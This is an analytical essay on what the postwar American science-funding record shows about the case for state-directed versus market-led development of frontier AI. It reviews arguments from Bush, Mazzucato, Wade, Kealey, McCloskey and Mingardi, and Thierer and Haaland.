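# Industrial policy and open markets in frontier AI research: what the postwar American science system does and does not show

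## How the postwar American science system worked

In the American science system that developed after 1945, federal agencies pay for research, and universities, firms and national laboratories carry out most of it. While the system grew, the United States led the world in most new technologies, including jet aircraft, computers, silicon chips and communications satellites. The government paid for much of the research, bought many of the first products, and kept most commercial markets open.

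Postwar America combined heavy public spending with open markets, which many people treat as rival ways to achieve technical progress. Because it had both, people still disagree about what its record shows. The latest disagreement is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people conclude from the record that the state should direct AI development, some that it should stay out of the way, and some that it should direct part of the work and deregulate the rest.

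*Industrial policy* is government action meant to change which industries or technologies a country has, whether by subsidy, purchase, protection, ownership or direction. *Market openness* means free entry for firms, free trade, and few permissions needed before building or selling a product. A government can combine the two by paying for half the research in an industry while letting any firm enter it. It can also spend nothing and shut out foreign rivals with a tariff. *Procurement* is government buying, such as an air force ordering a thousand computers. If the air force pays a university to study semiconductors, it is funding research.

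Basic research is work "performed without thought of practical ends", according to *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the president by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran civilian war research. Applied research looks for the answer to a particular practical problem. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2019) defines development as systematic work that uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes or to improve old ones. Development costs far more than basic or applied research, and forgetting this causes much confusion about the American record.

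### The wartime office

Before the war, the federal government paid for little research outside its own laboratories. Bush estimated 1940 research spending at $240 million by industry, $69 million within government, and $31 million in colleges and universities.

In June 1940, as France fell, Bush and three other heads of scientific institutions (Karl Compton of MIT, James Conant of Harvard and Frank Jewett of Bell Laboratories) proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists start work on weapons. Roosevelt created a committee that month. A year later he made it part of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Bush led. The new office added a medical branch and received money from Congress.

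Gross and Sampat (2020) report in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that the office's leaders decided at the outset to hire universities and firms rather than do the research themselves, a radical step at the time. They also had to invent a form of contract for this work. A typical contract named a problem and a date for a final report but left the method to the contractor, so the government was in effect buying research effort, with no guarantee of a device. It ran for perhaps six months, on the understanding that the office would extend it if the work went well.

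The office intended contractors neither to profit nor to lose money. On top of direct costs, it at first paid universities overheads equal to 50% of their labour costs, and firms 100%. Its accountants later found that about half of the largest contractors had received too much. By the end, the office had spent over $536 million (nearly $8 billion in 2020 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts. That was ten to a hundred times what the government had previously put into science. The office funded places that already had the talent, and ten states received 90% of the money.

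Several companies refused to sign the first contracts, which let the government decide who would own any invention. They had spent years of their own money on the same problems and feared losing the rights to a rival. The office gave way and let most industrial contractors have first claim on their patents, while the government kept a free licence for military use. The office kept the terms that favoured public ownership for medical research and for the big university laboratories working on radar and rockets.

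Very little of the wartime office's work was basic research. The armed services brought problems, scientists judged which of them looked soluble, and where nobody knew the right approach the office paid for several at once, as it did with penicillin and atomic fission. Conant thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. The office ran a very well-managed programme of applied work and development for one customer that badly wanted the results, so its success is not an example of what curiosity-driven science can achieve.

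### Bush against Kilgore

Senator Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia, was already asking what should follow the war. *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, a 1995 essay by the historian Kevles, says he cheerfully admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science. But hearings on wartime mobilisation had taught him what research could do, and he wanted the government to plan it for social ends such as help for small business, pollution control and cheap rural electricity.

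Kilgore introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945. According to Mazuzan's official history, *The National Science Foundation*, the bills aimed to create a broad agency that would fund applied as well as basic research, include the social sciences, spread its money across the country and answer to elected officials. Kilgore also wanted the public to own the patents on inventions it had paid for.

Bush agreed that federal support should continue but disliked nearly everything else in the plan. Partly to forestall Kilgore, he arranged for Roosevelt to ask him for a report, which he delivered in July 1945. It proposed a National Research Foundation, with a board that would choose its own director. The foundation would run no laboratories, but would make commitments of five years or more to outside institutions and let them choose their methods and staff. The institutions would normally keep their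 patents and give the government a free licence. Bush offered no formula for sharing money among the states because he thought it should go to the best scientists.

Bush trusted firms, rather than the state, to turn knowledge into products, because "the commercial incentive can be relied upon for that". He wanted to help them with clearer tax treatment of research spending and a more reliable patent system. He also recognized that public money could displace private money, which economists now call *crowding out*. He thought his plan would limit this effect but not avoid it altogether, and that the country's need for research justified the risk. People who want more public spending on AI and people who want less interference with AI companies can therefore both quote him accurately.

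Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it, writing that a foundation run by a part-time board of scientists would be "divorced from control by the people". The law he signed in May 1950 let the president appoint both the director and the board. It also told the new National Science Foundation to avoid "undue concentration" of its funds, but did not require any particular geographic distribution. Mazuzan points out that no one seriously questioned during the five years of debate whether the government should pay for science.

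### What grew up instead

While the politicians argued, other agencies took over most federal support for research. The Navy's Office of Naval Research, approved in 1946, funded much unclassified basic research with little bearing on ships, let scientists publish the results, and brought in eminent researchers to judge the projects. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created the same year, took over the atomic bomb project's facilities and became a leading funder of physics. The National Institutes of Health took on medical research, adding grants for outside researchers to the work of its own laboratories.

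The National Science Foundation began with a broad mandate and little money. Vannevar Bush had suggested $33.5 million for the first year, but the foundation's first full budget, for 1952, was $3.5 million.

The remaining parts of the system came after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1958 the government set up the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) for civilian space work and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Defense Department for ambitious military research.

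So there was no single plan or science budget, and the money went mostly to weapons. Kevles estimates that about 90% of federal research and development money in the early postwar years came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose research was overwhelmingly military. The Korean War more than quadrupled the defence research budget, to $3.1 billion in 1953. By 1956 defence projects accounted for over half of research spending in American industry. The defence share of federal research spending then fell from three quarters in 1957 to a little under half in 1967, as the space programme and medical research expanded.

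Most of the money also went to development. In 1953, development took 66% of all American R&D spending, public and private, and basic research took 9%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. In the same series, firms did 63% of federally funded R&D in 1957 and universities did 4%. By 2023, universities did 31% and firms 19%. Basic research received roughly 7% of federal R&D spending in 1957 and about 16% in 1967.

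The typical federal research dollar of the 1950s paid a company to develop military hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of a government that paid professors to follow their curiosity and then waited for industries to appear. Bush lost the argument over who would control the money, but the small part of the system that funded university science still ran much as he had hoped. Agencies listened to leading scientists about what was worth studying and gave grants to the people those scientists thought most capable.

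### The linear model

In the popular picture, known as the *linear model*, basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and then to new industry. Bush's language encourages this view. He called basic research "scientific capital" and "the pacemaker of technological progress", and wrote that new products rest on principles worked out "in the purest realms of science".

Bush himself may not have believed in so simple a model. Historians have debated whether his report affirmed it at all, as Backhouse and Maas note. In his account of penicillin, for instance, Bush gave much of the credit to the government's coordination of the development stage. *Science*, a White House report on research policy (Kratsios 2026), says the model was a simplification even in 1945.

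The best-known correction to the linear model came from the political scientist Donald Stokes. CSPO's *Science*, a science-policy scholar's essay replying to the White House report, explains his scheme with three examples. Niels Bohr studied the atom to understand it, and Thomas Edison wanted things that worked. Louis Pasteur wanted both, and his practical problems led him to fundamental discoveries. If much research is like Pasteur's, a user's need can lead to new science, and a government that buys things that are difficult to make may stimulate science as surely as one that gives grants. The essay also notes that American policy has been moving away from the linear model since the 1970s, through patent rights for universities, research consortia and help for small firms.

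The linear model matters to the AI dispute because, if industry follows from basic science, the state need only fund the science. Otherwise, the postwar success of American industry needs another explanation, such as other things the government did or what firms did without it.

### Why firms underinvest in research

The economic case for public funding does not depend on the linear model. According to the George W. Bush Presidential Center's *Building and sustaining U.S. preeminence in science and technology*, federal officials had a rough version of the case by the end of the war: firms would not pay for basic research on a large scale because they could not patent scientific findings and collect the gains. The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, developed this idea into a full argument about market failure.

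Suppose a research project costs 100. The firm that pays for it would earn 60, and society as a whole, including the firm, would gain 200. The firm would lose 40, so it doesn't fund the project, and society misses a net gain of 100. The 140 that the firm wouldn't capture is a *spillover*, a benefit to people who didn't pay for the research. They might be rivals who copy the idea, customers who get a better product for the same price, or researchers in an unrelated field. A public grant of slightly more than 40 would make the project profitable for the firm. If no firm will take it on, whatever the grant, the government can pay a university the full 100, and society still gains more than it spends.

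Nelson argued that basic research suffers most, because nobody can foresee where its results will be useful, and they are often useful in businesses the sponsor is not in. Arrow added that patents are an imperfect remedy. Knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to share, and a patent that raises the firm's 60 does so by charging people for it. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth until he has heard it, and by then he has no need to pay.

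The argument is good, but it proves less than people sometimes take from it. If the firm expected to earn 110 instead of 60, it would do the project anyway, and a grant of 40 would add 40 to its profits without buying any extra research. Nobody is given these numbers for a real project, so the size of the problem has to be measured. The argument also does not show that officials can tell a project worth 200 from one worth 20. And it supports only paying for research, so defending large defence orders or a tariff requires a further argument.

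### Who has paid for basic research

For several decades the government paid for most basic research, as one would expect if private firms neglect it. The table gives shares calculated from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*.

| Year | Federal government | Business | Universities, charities and state governments |
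|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 57.6% | 33.5% | 8.9% |
| 1967 | 72.0% | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| 1980 | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| 1990 | 61.0% | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| 2010 | 52.5% | 22.8% | 24.7% |
| 2023 | 40.5% | 34.9% | 24.6% |

The federal share first passed 70% in 1964, peaked in 1967, and was still about 70% in 1980. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* puts it at 40% for 2024, with business at 34%.

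Federal spending on basic research grew between 1967 and 2023, but its share of the total fell because everyone else's spending grew faster. After inflation, federal spending was about three and a half times as large in 2023 as in 1967, while business spending was fourteen times as large.

The first row shows that business paid for about a third of American basic research in 1953, much as it does today, so the years of federal dominance look more like a long exception than the normal state. This slightly weakens the simplest version of the Nelson and Arrow argument, since firms evidently pay for a good deal of basic research under some conditions. It does not refute the argument, because Nelson and Arrow claimed that firms would do too little, and business's share of the total does not show how much would have been enough.

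Business now funds a much larger share of all research and development, 75% in 2024. Anyone applying the postwar record to AI is therefore drawing on a period when the government was the main funder of research, which it no longer is.

People ask three questions about that record. The first is whether public research funding produced knowledge and growth that private money would not have produced, or displaced private effort. The second is whether military orders created industries such as computing, or whether the armed forces merely bought early from firms that would have found other customers. The third is whether American firms became strong because tariffs and buying rules sheltered them, or because rivals were free to challenge them. Each answer depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the policy.

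## The case that the state built the lead and should build the next one

People who want the state to direct AI development tend to read the postwar record in a simple way: public money started the important technologies, and private money arrived once they looked safe. The economist Mariana Mazzucato gave this reading its best-known name in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011), a pamphlet that challenged the British government's plan to shrink the state and let private enterprise take up the slack. Her argument, there and in later work, runs roughly as follows:

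1. Public agencies took the earliest risks on the technologies behind recent growth, when private investors would not.
2. In doing so they created new markets, which is more than repairing faults in existing ones.
3. Those who bear the risks of an investment should share in its gains.
4. So the public deserves a share of what these technologies earn, and governments should lead in the same way again.

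### Risk, markets and rewards

The claim about risk depends on the difference between investments whose odds can be estimated and those whose odds nobody knows. Mazzucato thinks that venture capitalists avoid the second kind because they want their money back quickly. She points out that a National Science Foundation grant paid for the algorithm behind Google's search engine, and that British public laboratories made the antibody discoveries on which biotechnology firms later built. She concludes from such cases that the computer, internet and biotechnology revolutions would not have happened without the state in the lead. The cases show that public money came first, but not that it was necessary, since a private sponsor might still have turned up a few years later.

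Nelson and Arrow held that firms invest too little in research. In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*, Mazzucato (2022) replies that a wholly new field has no market yet for firms to underinvest in. American agencies therefore went well beyond basic research. They funded applied work, financed small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, and bought early products such as semiconductors. In practice, Mazzucato's argument justifies a much wider range of spending than Nelson and Arrow's, although an economist who follows them could call a missing market a very large market failure.

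She denies that this is "picking winners". She says the government should choose a direction, such as reaching the Moon, and support any organisation willing to help, which she calls "picking the willing". She also expects bold public investment to attract, or *crowd in*, private money because firms can then see where growth will come from.

Mazzucato's favourite example about rewards dates from 2009, when the Department of Energy guaranteed loans of $465 million to the carmaker Tesla and about $500 million to the solar panel maker Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later and the public took the loss. Tesla prospered, but the government had arranged to receive three million Tesla shares only if the company failed to repay, when they would have been worth least. Mazzucato would have reversed the condition. In the 2022 essay she writes that the rise in Tesla's share price from $9 to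 $90 by 2013 would have covered the Solyndra loss and paid for another round of investments, but three million shares gaining $81 each come to $243 million, about half of what Solyndra borrowed. Her 2026 book excerpt, *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, puts the 2013 price between $258 and $479, which would cover the loss easily but contradicts her earlier figure. Her principle still holds despite the bad arithmetic, since a lender who pays for the failures needs some of the profit from the successes.

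Some economists answer that the public already collects its share through taxes and spillovers. Mazzucato replies that companies avoid the taxes and use patents to block the spillovers. She accepts that basic research and education need not earn the state a direct return, and seeks a return mainly where public money goes to particular companies and technologies. By that distinction, the public has a weaker claim on today's AI companies for old university grants than for any loans, subsidies or computing power it gives them now. Mazzucato doesn't always keep to the distinction, because in the same essay she proposes a profit-sharing clause for grants like the one behind Google.

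### The hidden developmental state

Robert Wade, a political economist at the London School of Economics, thinks so few Americans know about the government's role because officials have hidden it on purpose. In *The American paradox* (Wade, 2017), he argues that the United States has practised industrial policy since its founding. For decades after the war, military spending provided cover, because even politicians who believed in free markets accepted that the government should pay for new weapons. In the 1980s, as Japanese and German firms overtook American ones, officials noticed that military technology was spreading unevenly to civilian industry. Agencies began linking firms, universities and laboratories to turn research into products. By then "industrial policy" had become a term of abuse. One official told researchers that the programmes were "a de facto industrial policy, but we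 cannot use that term", so his colleagues called it R&D policy.

Wade contrasts two programmes to show why they kept quiet. In 1999 the CIA set up a venture capital fund, In-Q-Tel, to get new technology directly from small companies. The fund presented itself as a partner of private investors and escaped attack, and other agencies copied it. The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program did similar work in public view. Opponents in Congress cut its budget repeatedly from 1994, and it closed in 2007.

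The sociologist Fred Block calls this arrangement a "hidden developmental state" in *Swimming Against the Current* (2008). A developmental state deliberately builds up industries, as Japan's did after the war. Block, Keller and Negoita (2024), in *Revisiting the Hidden Developmental State*, find that the American version has grown since 2008, with new money from laws passed under the Biden administration, and that most voters still don't see it.

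The best-known numbers for this view come from *R&D Magazine*'s annual awards for the top hundred innovations. *Where Do Innovations Come From?* (Block and Keller, 2008) traced who had produced a sample of the winners. Large firms working alone produced about 80% of the American winners in the 1970s. By the 2000s, about two thirds came from collaborations between organisations. Block and Keller also found that 77 of the 88 American organisations behind the 2006 winners had received federal funding. Mazzucato later described 77 of 88 innovations as "fully dependent" on federal research support. Nintil's blog post *Where do innovations really come from?* rightly objects that receiving some federal money is not the same as being fully dependent on it.

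The awards also don't match the longer history of federal funding. Block and Keller note that the federal government paid for about two thirds of American R&D in the three decades after the war. Yet at the end of that period, big companies working alone were still winning most of the awards. The awards are decent evidence that the public role in civilian innovation grew after 1980, but they don't help much to explain how the United States gained its lead.

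Wade wavers about how much anyone can prove. He first says that the benefits of American industrial policy far exceed its costs "by any plausible measure", but later concedes that judging the programmes is "inevitably difficult and open to dispute". He reports, for instance, that firms with Advanced Technology Program money finished their research in half the time that rejected applicants took. But officials presumably chose the more promising applicants, who might have been faster anyway. His best argument is that the internet alone must have repaid whatever the government lost elsewhere, but that depends on what would have happened without the government.

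### Externalities, coordination and public inputs

The case for industrial policy also has a general theoretical basis that doesn't depend on any reading of American history. The economists Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik give three reasons it could help: externalities, coordination failures and public inputs.

An *externality* is an effect on people who are not party to a transaction. The research spillover is one example. National security may be another, if a domestic chip industry protects a country from a blockade and its customers don't pay for that protection.

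A *coordination failure* occurs when several investments would be profitable together but none is profitable alone. Suppose a data centre would lose 20 without a new power line and earn 30 with one, and the company building the line would lose 20 without the data centre and earn 30 with it. Each company waits for the other, and neither builds. If the government promises to cover a loss of 20 for either company, both can safely build. Both then earn 30, and the government pays nothing. Two companies might arrange this by contract, so the case for public help is stronger when a project needs dozens of companies.

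*Public inputs*, such as technical standards and testing centres, are things that an industry needs but no single firm will provide, because its rivals would use them too. Unlike a road, a testing centre for wind turbines is no use to a bakery, so a government that provides such inputs has to decide which industries to help.

### From the record to AI

The most modest application to AI is a larger research budget. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, to reach $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. The government spent about $3.3 billion in 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, while private AI investment in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. CSIS sees the two kinds of money as complements. Public grants produce early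 ideas that firms build on, as they did in AI's first decades, and pay for work that offers little short-term return to any one company, such as research on privacy or on how models reach their outputs. This is a good reason for some public funding, but it doesn't show that $16 billion is the right amount.

*Reimagine the Endless Frontier*, from SCSP, a think tank concerned with competition with China, goes further and calls for raising total federal R&D spending to 1% of GDP by 2030. It also supports public *compute*, meaning chips and running time that the government provides to researchers, through the National AI Research Resource. The government would be the first buyer of new technologies, and the country would take on national programmes in the spirit of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, each with one manager accountable for the result. The report proposes only a task force to draw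 up a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.

The Trump administration already makes this comparison. The order that created its Genesis Mission in November 2025 calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission combines the data and supercomputers of the seventeen national laboratories to speed up science with AI. Benson Pham, a student author, thinks this leaves out private industry. His *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the *Hamiltonian Journal*, proposes a National AGI Consortium with public and private funding and a board made up mostly of private members. His models are the War Production Board, which organised American industry in the Second World War, the defence research agency DARPA, and SEMATECH, a chip-industry consortium that the Defense Department half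 funded. The consortium would speed up power connections, share compute, and fund research that no firm would pay for alone. It could not develop AGI products of its own, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

Mazzucato, Wade and Block offer little support for a single national AGI laboratory. Mazzucato warns against big prize projects that concentrate a government's investment in one place. Wade would like more central coordination, but he thinks spreading programmes across many agencies helped because it allowed more experiments. Pham's consortium is closer to what they admire.

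The claim that the public should share in the gains has moved fastest into practical politics. OpenAI has offered the federal government 5% of the company. In CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby reports that chief executive Sam Altman explained the offer by saying Americans should get more of AI's profits. Mallaby suggests Altman may be trying to make friends in government. Tech Policy Press describes a version in which the government takes small non-voting stakes in AI companies that benefit from public compute, defence contracts or help with energy, and pays the returns into a separate fund. This version fits Mazzucato's distinction well, because the public would be paid for specific help to specific firms.

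### What the money is for

Most of these proposals treat American leadership in AI as the goal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, accepts that the government has long shaped the industry through research money and purchasing, but asks what the public should get in return. Writing under the Biden administration, it found no coherent account of the public good in American AI policy. Spending on green technology was at least meant to limit climate change, but AI spending rested on an assumption that advances in AI are progress, and AI Now asks "progress toward what?" It is also sceptical of public compute. The research resource is meant to "democratize" AI, but it would leave ownership of chips and data centres as concentrated as before, and AI Now fears it could concentrate it further.

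Mazzucato is on AI Now's side. In her 2026 excerpt, she wants public missions to guide AI and suggests healthcare, climate action and democratic participation. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want public ownership without a race. If the two companies fail financially, Schneier and Sanders would turn the research side into something like a national laboratory and run the data centres as regulated utilities. They cite the American record in spaceflight and nuclear power, as advocates of a national AGI project might, but they want the new laboratories to make AI useful and give up the pursuit of AGI.

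People can agree entirely about the history and still want opposite things from the state. If a national project beat China to AGI, Pham would have what he wanted, but AI Now would still ask who had gained.

### Alic's objection

John Alic argues in *Endless Industrial Policy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2020) that every government practises industrial policy, since tariffs, patents and even safety rules favour some firms over others. He accepts industrial policy in general but thinks science funding is the wrong tool for making a whole country prosperous. Innovations come almost entirely from private firms, which need skilled technicians as well as scientists, and American policy neglects the technicians' training. Labour, patent and competition laws also strongly influence who receives the gains. In a labour market of some 160 million people, he considers it fanciful to expect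 more university research to produce shared prosperity.

Mazzucato's answer is to attach conditions to the money. She points to the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidised semiconductor factories but barred companies from spending the subsidy on share buybacks. Companies with projects above $150 million also had to plan for childcare and to share profits over a certain level. She would have gone further and put workers on company boards. In calling for such conditions, she concedes to Alic that research money alone won't spread the benefits. But her answer doesn't address his view that business interests have too much political power for such terms to become law, and that reducing that power has to come first.

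Alic also questions the history. He writes that DARPA's projects helped create the computer industry, but that this was not truly industrial policy, because the agency was trying to equip the armed forces and the commercial benefits were incidental. If industrial policy means action *intended* to change a country's industries, he is right about much of the postwar record. The government created industries while pursuing better weapons, which is weaker evidence than it looks of what a government can do when it sets out to create one. Wade can point to the programmes of the 1980s and later, which did have commercial aims, but he finds their returns hard to measure.

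Finally, Alic warns that "missions cannot simply be declared". They need lasting political support, which defence gets almost automatically and which NASA lost after the Moon landings. Pham responds by proposing to spread the consortium's work among states with data centres, defence contractors and research universities, so that their members of Congress will defend it. That might sustain funding, but it would also give those members a reason to defend the programme when it was failing. Pham relies on competitive bidding, independent audits and the five-year renewal to prevent this.

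### One customer and a fixed goal

The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land a man on the Moon and bring him back. Each had one customer, the government, which could tell when the job was done. Skeptics of the comparison with AI say that AI has neither a single customer nor a clear end point. AI companies sell to many kinds of buyers, who care about price, and Pham himself calls AGI "conceptually contested", so the government might not be able to tell when a national project was finished.

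Wade's account of wind power supports the doubters. As Apollo ended, NASA took up wind turbines as new work. Its managers tried to leap past existing designs, paid little attention to cost, and hired aerospace contractors for whom turbines were a sideline. They largely failed to produce a turbine worth selling. In Denmark, enthusiasts improved the machines they already had, and the state added subsidies and a national centre that tested designs and helped makers and users solve problems together. By 1984 California had three quarters of the world's commercial wind capacity, but most turbines in the United States came from Denmark. American wind power also faced a stronger fossil fuel lobby, so NASA's methods may not fully explain the failure.

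Mazzucato grants that Apollo was simpler than the problems she has in mind, which involve changing laws and people's behaviour as well as technology. She replies that governments can break a broad challenge such as "protect the oceans" into missions with definite targets, such as "a plastic-free ocean", and let many organisations try to meet them. This works for AI if the target lies in another field, such as medicine, and AI is one of the tools, but it doesn't help anyone whose target is AGI.

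Pham's consortium avoids the difficulty differently. Instead of building AGI, it would take on jobs that can be finished, such as connecting data centres to the grid and agreeing on a standard test for models. That makes it the most workable of the national proposals, although it has little in common with the Manhattan Project.

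## The case that open markets and light regulation built the lead

People who want the government to leave AI companies alone argue that American firms grew strong after the war because anyone could start one, raise money and sell a new product without asking permission, and that public research was at most a help. The strict version is that the country would have done as well, or better, if the government had never paid for civilian science. People with a more moderate view are happy for the government to fund research in general, but don't want it to choose industries, firms or technologies.

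### American industry before federal science

Terence Kealey, a biochemist at the University of Buckingham, defends the strict version in Cato Unbound's *The Case against Public Science* (2013). He starts with Britain, which led the world economy in the nineteenth century while its government spent almost nothing on science. The French and German governments spent heavily on research, yet Kealey says their economies did not catch up with Britain's in that century. The United States overtook Britain in income per person around 1890, and as late as 1940 private sources still paid for about three quarters of American research. Much of the public money went to agriculture and defence.

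Economic historians usually reply that America's lead before 1940 was mainly in mass production. Its firms made cars, steel and machinery cheaply and in huge numbers, helped by rich natural resources and a large home market. They didn't need to lead the world in science to do this, and much of the science they used came from Europe, some of it from German state universities. Bush argued in 1945 that the country could no longer rely on a ruined Europe for basic knowledge. If this is right, the early record shows that a country can lead in cars without paying for much science, but it is a poor guide to industries that depend on new science.

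Kealey also attacks the theory of Nelson and Arrow, who thought firms would invest too little in research partly because rivals could copy the results cheaply. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 48 products that American firms had copied in the 1970s, and found that copying cost on average 65% as much as the original invention and took 70% as long. One reason is that people can't fully write down what they know. When Harry Collins followed the spread of a new kind of laser in 1971, he found that nobody had built one from written instructions alone. The scientists who succeeded had all visited a laboratory with a working laser.

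Kealey adds that a firm can copy an invention only if it already employs researchers good enough to understand it. He puts the cost of employing them at 35% of the cost of the original invention. Added to the 65% for the copying itself, this makes copying as expensive as inventing, which he thinks removes the case for subsidy. Only the 65% was measured, and he chose the 35% to bring the total to 100%. A firm can also use the same researchers to copy many inventions, which makes each copy cheaper.

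Even if copying were as expensive as inventing, customers and researchers in other fields would still benefit from an invention, and the firm that made it couldn't charge all of them. Kealey gives a good reason to think that firms underinvest less than Nelson and Arrow feared, particularly in finished products, but he doesn't show that they invest enough.

Kealey's last argument is that public money crowds out private research. The College Fix's *Professor makes case for Trump's cuts, returning scientific research to private sector* reports an interview in which he said government funding "takes the best scientists out of industry" and puts them in universities. This must be partly true in the short run, when the number of good scientists is fixed, but in the long run public money also trains more of them. Only statistical evidence can show which effect is larger. The same article reports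 that Kealey doesn't oppose all government funding of science but wants more of the funding to be private, a milder position than the one in his 2013 essay.

### Inputs and causes

In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), the economist Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi, a historian of political thought, defend the strict version by attacking Mazzucato. They argue that the modern world grew rich because people became free to use their ingenuity, and that state direction had little to do with it. They accuse Mazzucato of mistaking an input for a cause.

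McCloskey and Mingardi's best example is the touch screen. Mazzucato credits the government with it because a National Science Foundation scholarship helped pay for the doctorate of Wayne Westerman, who later co-founded a touch-screen company. In a summary of their book for AIER, a free-market research institute, McCloskey and Mingardi answer that the city built the road outside Google's office, and nobody thinks the city caused the search engine. Before calling something a cause, we have to ask what people would have done without it. Westerman might have found another scholarship, and Google could have rented an office on another road.

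Government money is also hard to avoid. Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, notes that public spending in most Western democracies grew from about 10% of GDP to more than 40% during the twentieth century, so it would be surprising if none of it had gone to work connected with an important invention. The same reasoning weakens Block and Keller's finding that most of the organisations behind the 2006 innovation awards had received federal money. Nobody can tell whether the money made a difference without knowing what share of similar organisations that won nothing had also received it.

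The objection works well against a student scholarship, but less well against a large programme that nobody else was offering to fund. Mingardi quotes the economic historian Price Fishback, who thinks the military's role in the early internet was "clearly sufficient" to develop the technology but "arguably" not necessary. Fishback's judgement is sensible, but it gives the military much more credit than the builders of Google's road. McCloskey and Mingardi reserve the word "sufficient" for things like a free society, yet many free societies have produced no search engine. McCloskey (2021) uses a better standard when she looks for combinations of conditions that were *jointly* sufficient, and public research could easily be one of those conditions.

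Mingardi also complains that Mazzucato treats lucky by-products as if somebody had planned them. Her case for missions depends on the government having chosen the right direction, and he sees no sign that the officials who paid for a military network had anything like the commercial internet in mind. Like Alic's similar point about the computer industry, this counts against deliberate planning but has no bearing on whether the spending was useful.

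### General support without targets

Adam Thierer and Connor Haaland of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, set out the moderate version of this case in *Does the United States Need a More Targeted Industrial Policy* (2021). They arrange government policies on a scale from targeted to general. The targeted end includes nationalised firms and bailouts, while the general end includes low and simple taxes, secure property rights, free trade, liberal immigration rules and public support for basic research.

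Thierer and Haaland would keep this general support, though they warn that even it is wasteful. In one survey, leaders of federally funded projects said they spent 42% of their research time on those projects meeting official requirements. When the government wants a particular result, Thierer and Haaland prefer prizes. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million in a contest for driverless vehicles, and nobody won. A Stanford team won a $2 million prize the following year. DARPA set the goal but left the method to the competitors, and it had to pay the prize only if someone succeeded.

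Thierer and Haaland credit America's lead in digital technology to venture capital, free entry and *permissionless innovation*, the principle that people may try new technology without prior approval unless someone shows it would do serious harm. They cite a study of 1,339 public American companies founded after 1974, in which the 42% backed by venture capitalists did 85% of the group's research and development.

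Mazzucato replies that venture capitalists arrived after public money had made the technologies safer to invest in. The study can't settle this, because a company that raised private money in 1980 might have been selling something that a defence contract paid for in 1965. Thierer and Haaland themselves quote three economists who write that Silicon Valley and the technology firms around Boston "certainly benefited from federal research funds", although neither region grew out of a federal plan. But Mazzucato claims too much when she extends her rule to the railways. Mingardi points out that private companies pioneered railways and governments later nationalised some of them, though American railways received large grants of public land.

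If public money came first and private money followed, that weakens Kealey's argument but not Thierer and Haaland's, since they want the government to fund early research and investors to take over. They disagree with Mazzucato about later government support, such as loans to a carmaker or a solar company.

They define industrial policy as a deliberate attempt to change which industries a country has. A failed plan for a European search engine therefore counts against industrial policy, but the internet doesn't count in its favour because it was a by-product of defence research. This definition is fair for judging a new national AI plan, which would be deliberate, but not for measuring how much the government contributed after 1945.

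### Why officials might choose badly

Both versions draw on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns particular places and moments. A factory manager knows which machine is idle, and a shopkeeper knows which fault customers will forgive. No central office could collect all this before it went out of date. Prices partly solve the problem. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses it economises without needing to know why. Arthur Diamond, an economist quoted in the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020), applies the argument to invention. He argues that entrepreneurs live with a problem and can follow a hunch about it, while officials lack the detailed information and can't gamble on hunches.

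This argument is strong against officials who specify a design, but weaker against an agency that hires experts, names a problem and pays for several approaches at once, as the wartime research office did. It hardly applies to basic science, which has no market prices to guide decisions.

A second worry is *capture*, which happens when the firms that a programme or rule affects gain control of it. A subsidy is worth a great deal to the few firms that receive it and costs each taxpayer very little, so the firms lobby and the taxpayers don't. Established companies usually win because they already have lobbyists and future competitors don't. Thierer and Haaland describe how a 2021 Senate bill to compete with China in technology grew to more than 2,300 pages, including limits on the sale of shark fins. The senator who chaired the commerce committee added an amendment that could have helped Boeing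 and Blue Origin, both based in her state.

Private firms also have to stop when they run out of money, and public programmes often don't. Boudreaux, in *Mission Impossible*, compares two supersonic airliners. The British and French governments spent 14 years and more than $2 billion on Concorde, which never made a profit. Boeing, he says, saw that its own version would be unprofitable and cancelled it in 1971. But the American aircraft also had public money behind it. Thierer and Haaland list it among the government's failures because federal agencies spent over a billion dollars on it before Congress ended the funding. So the comparison shows that a legislature can stop a bad project, which is nearly the opposite of Boudreaux's lesson.

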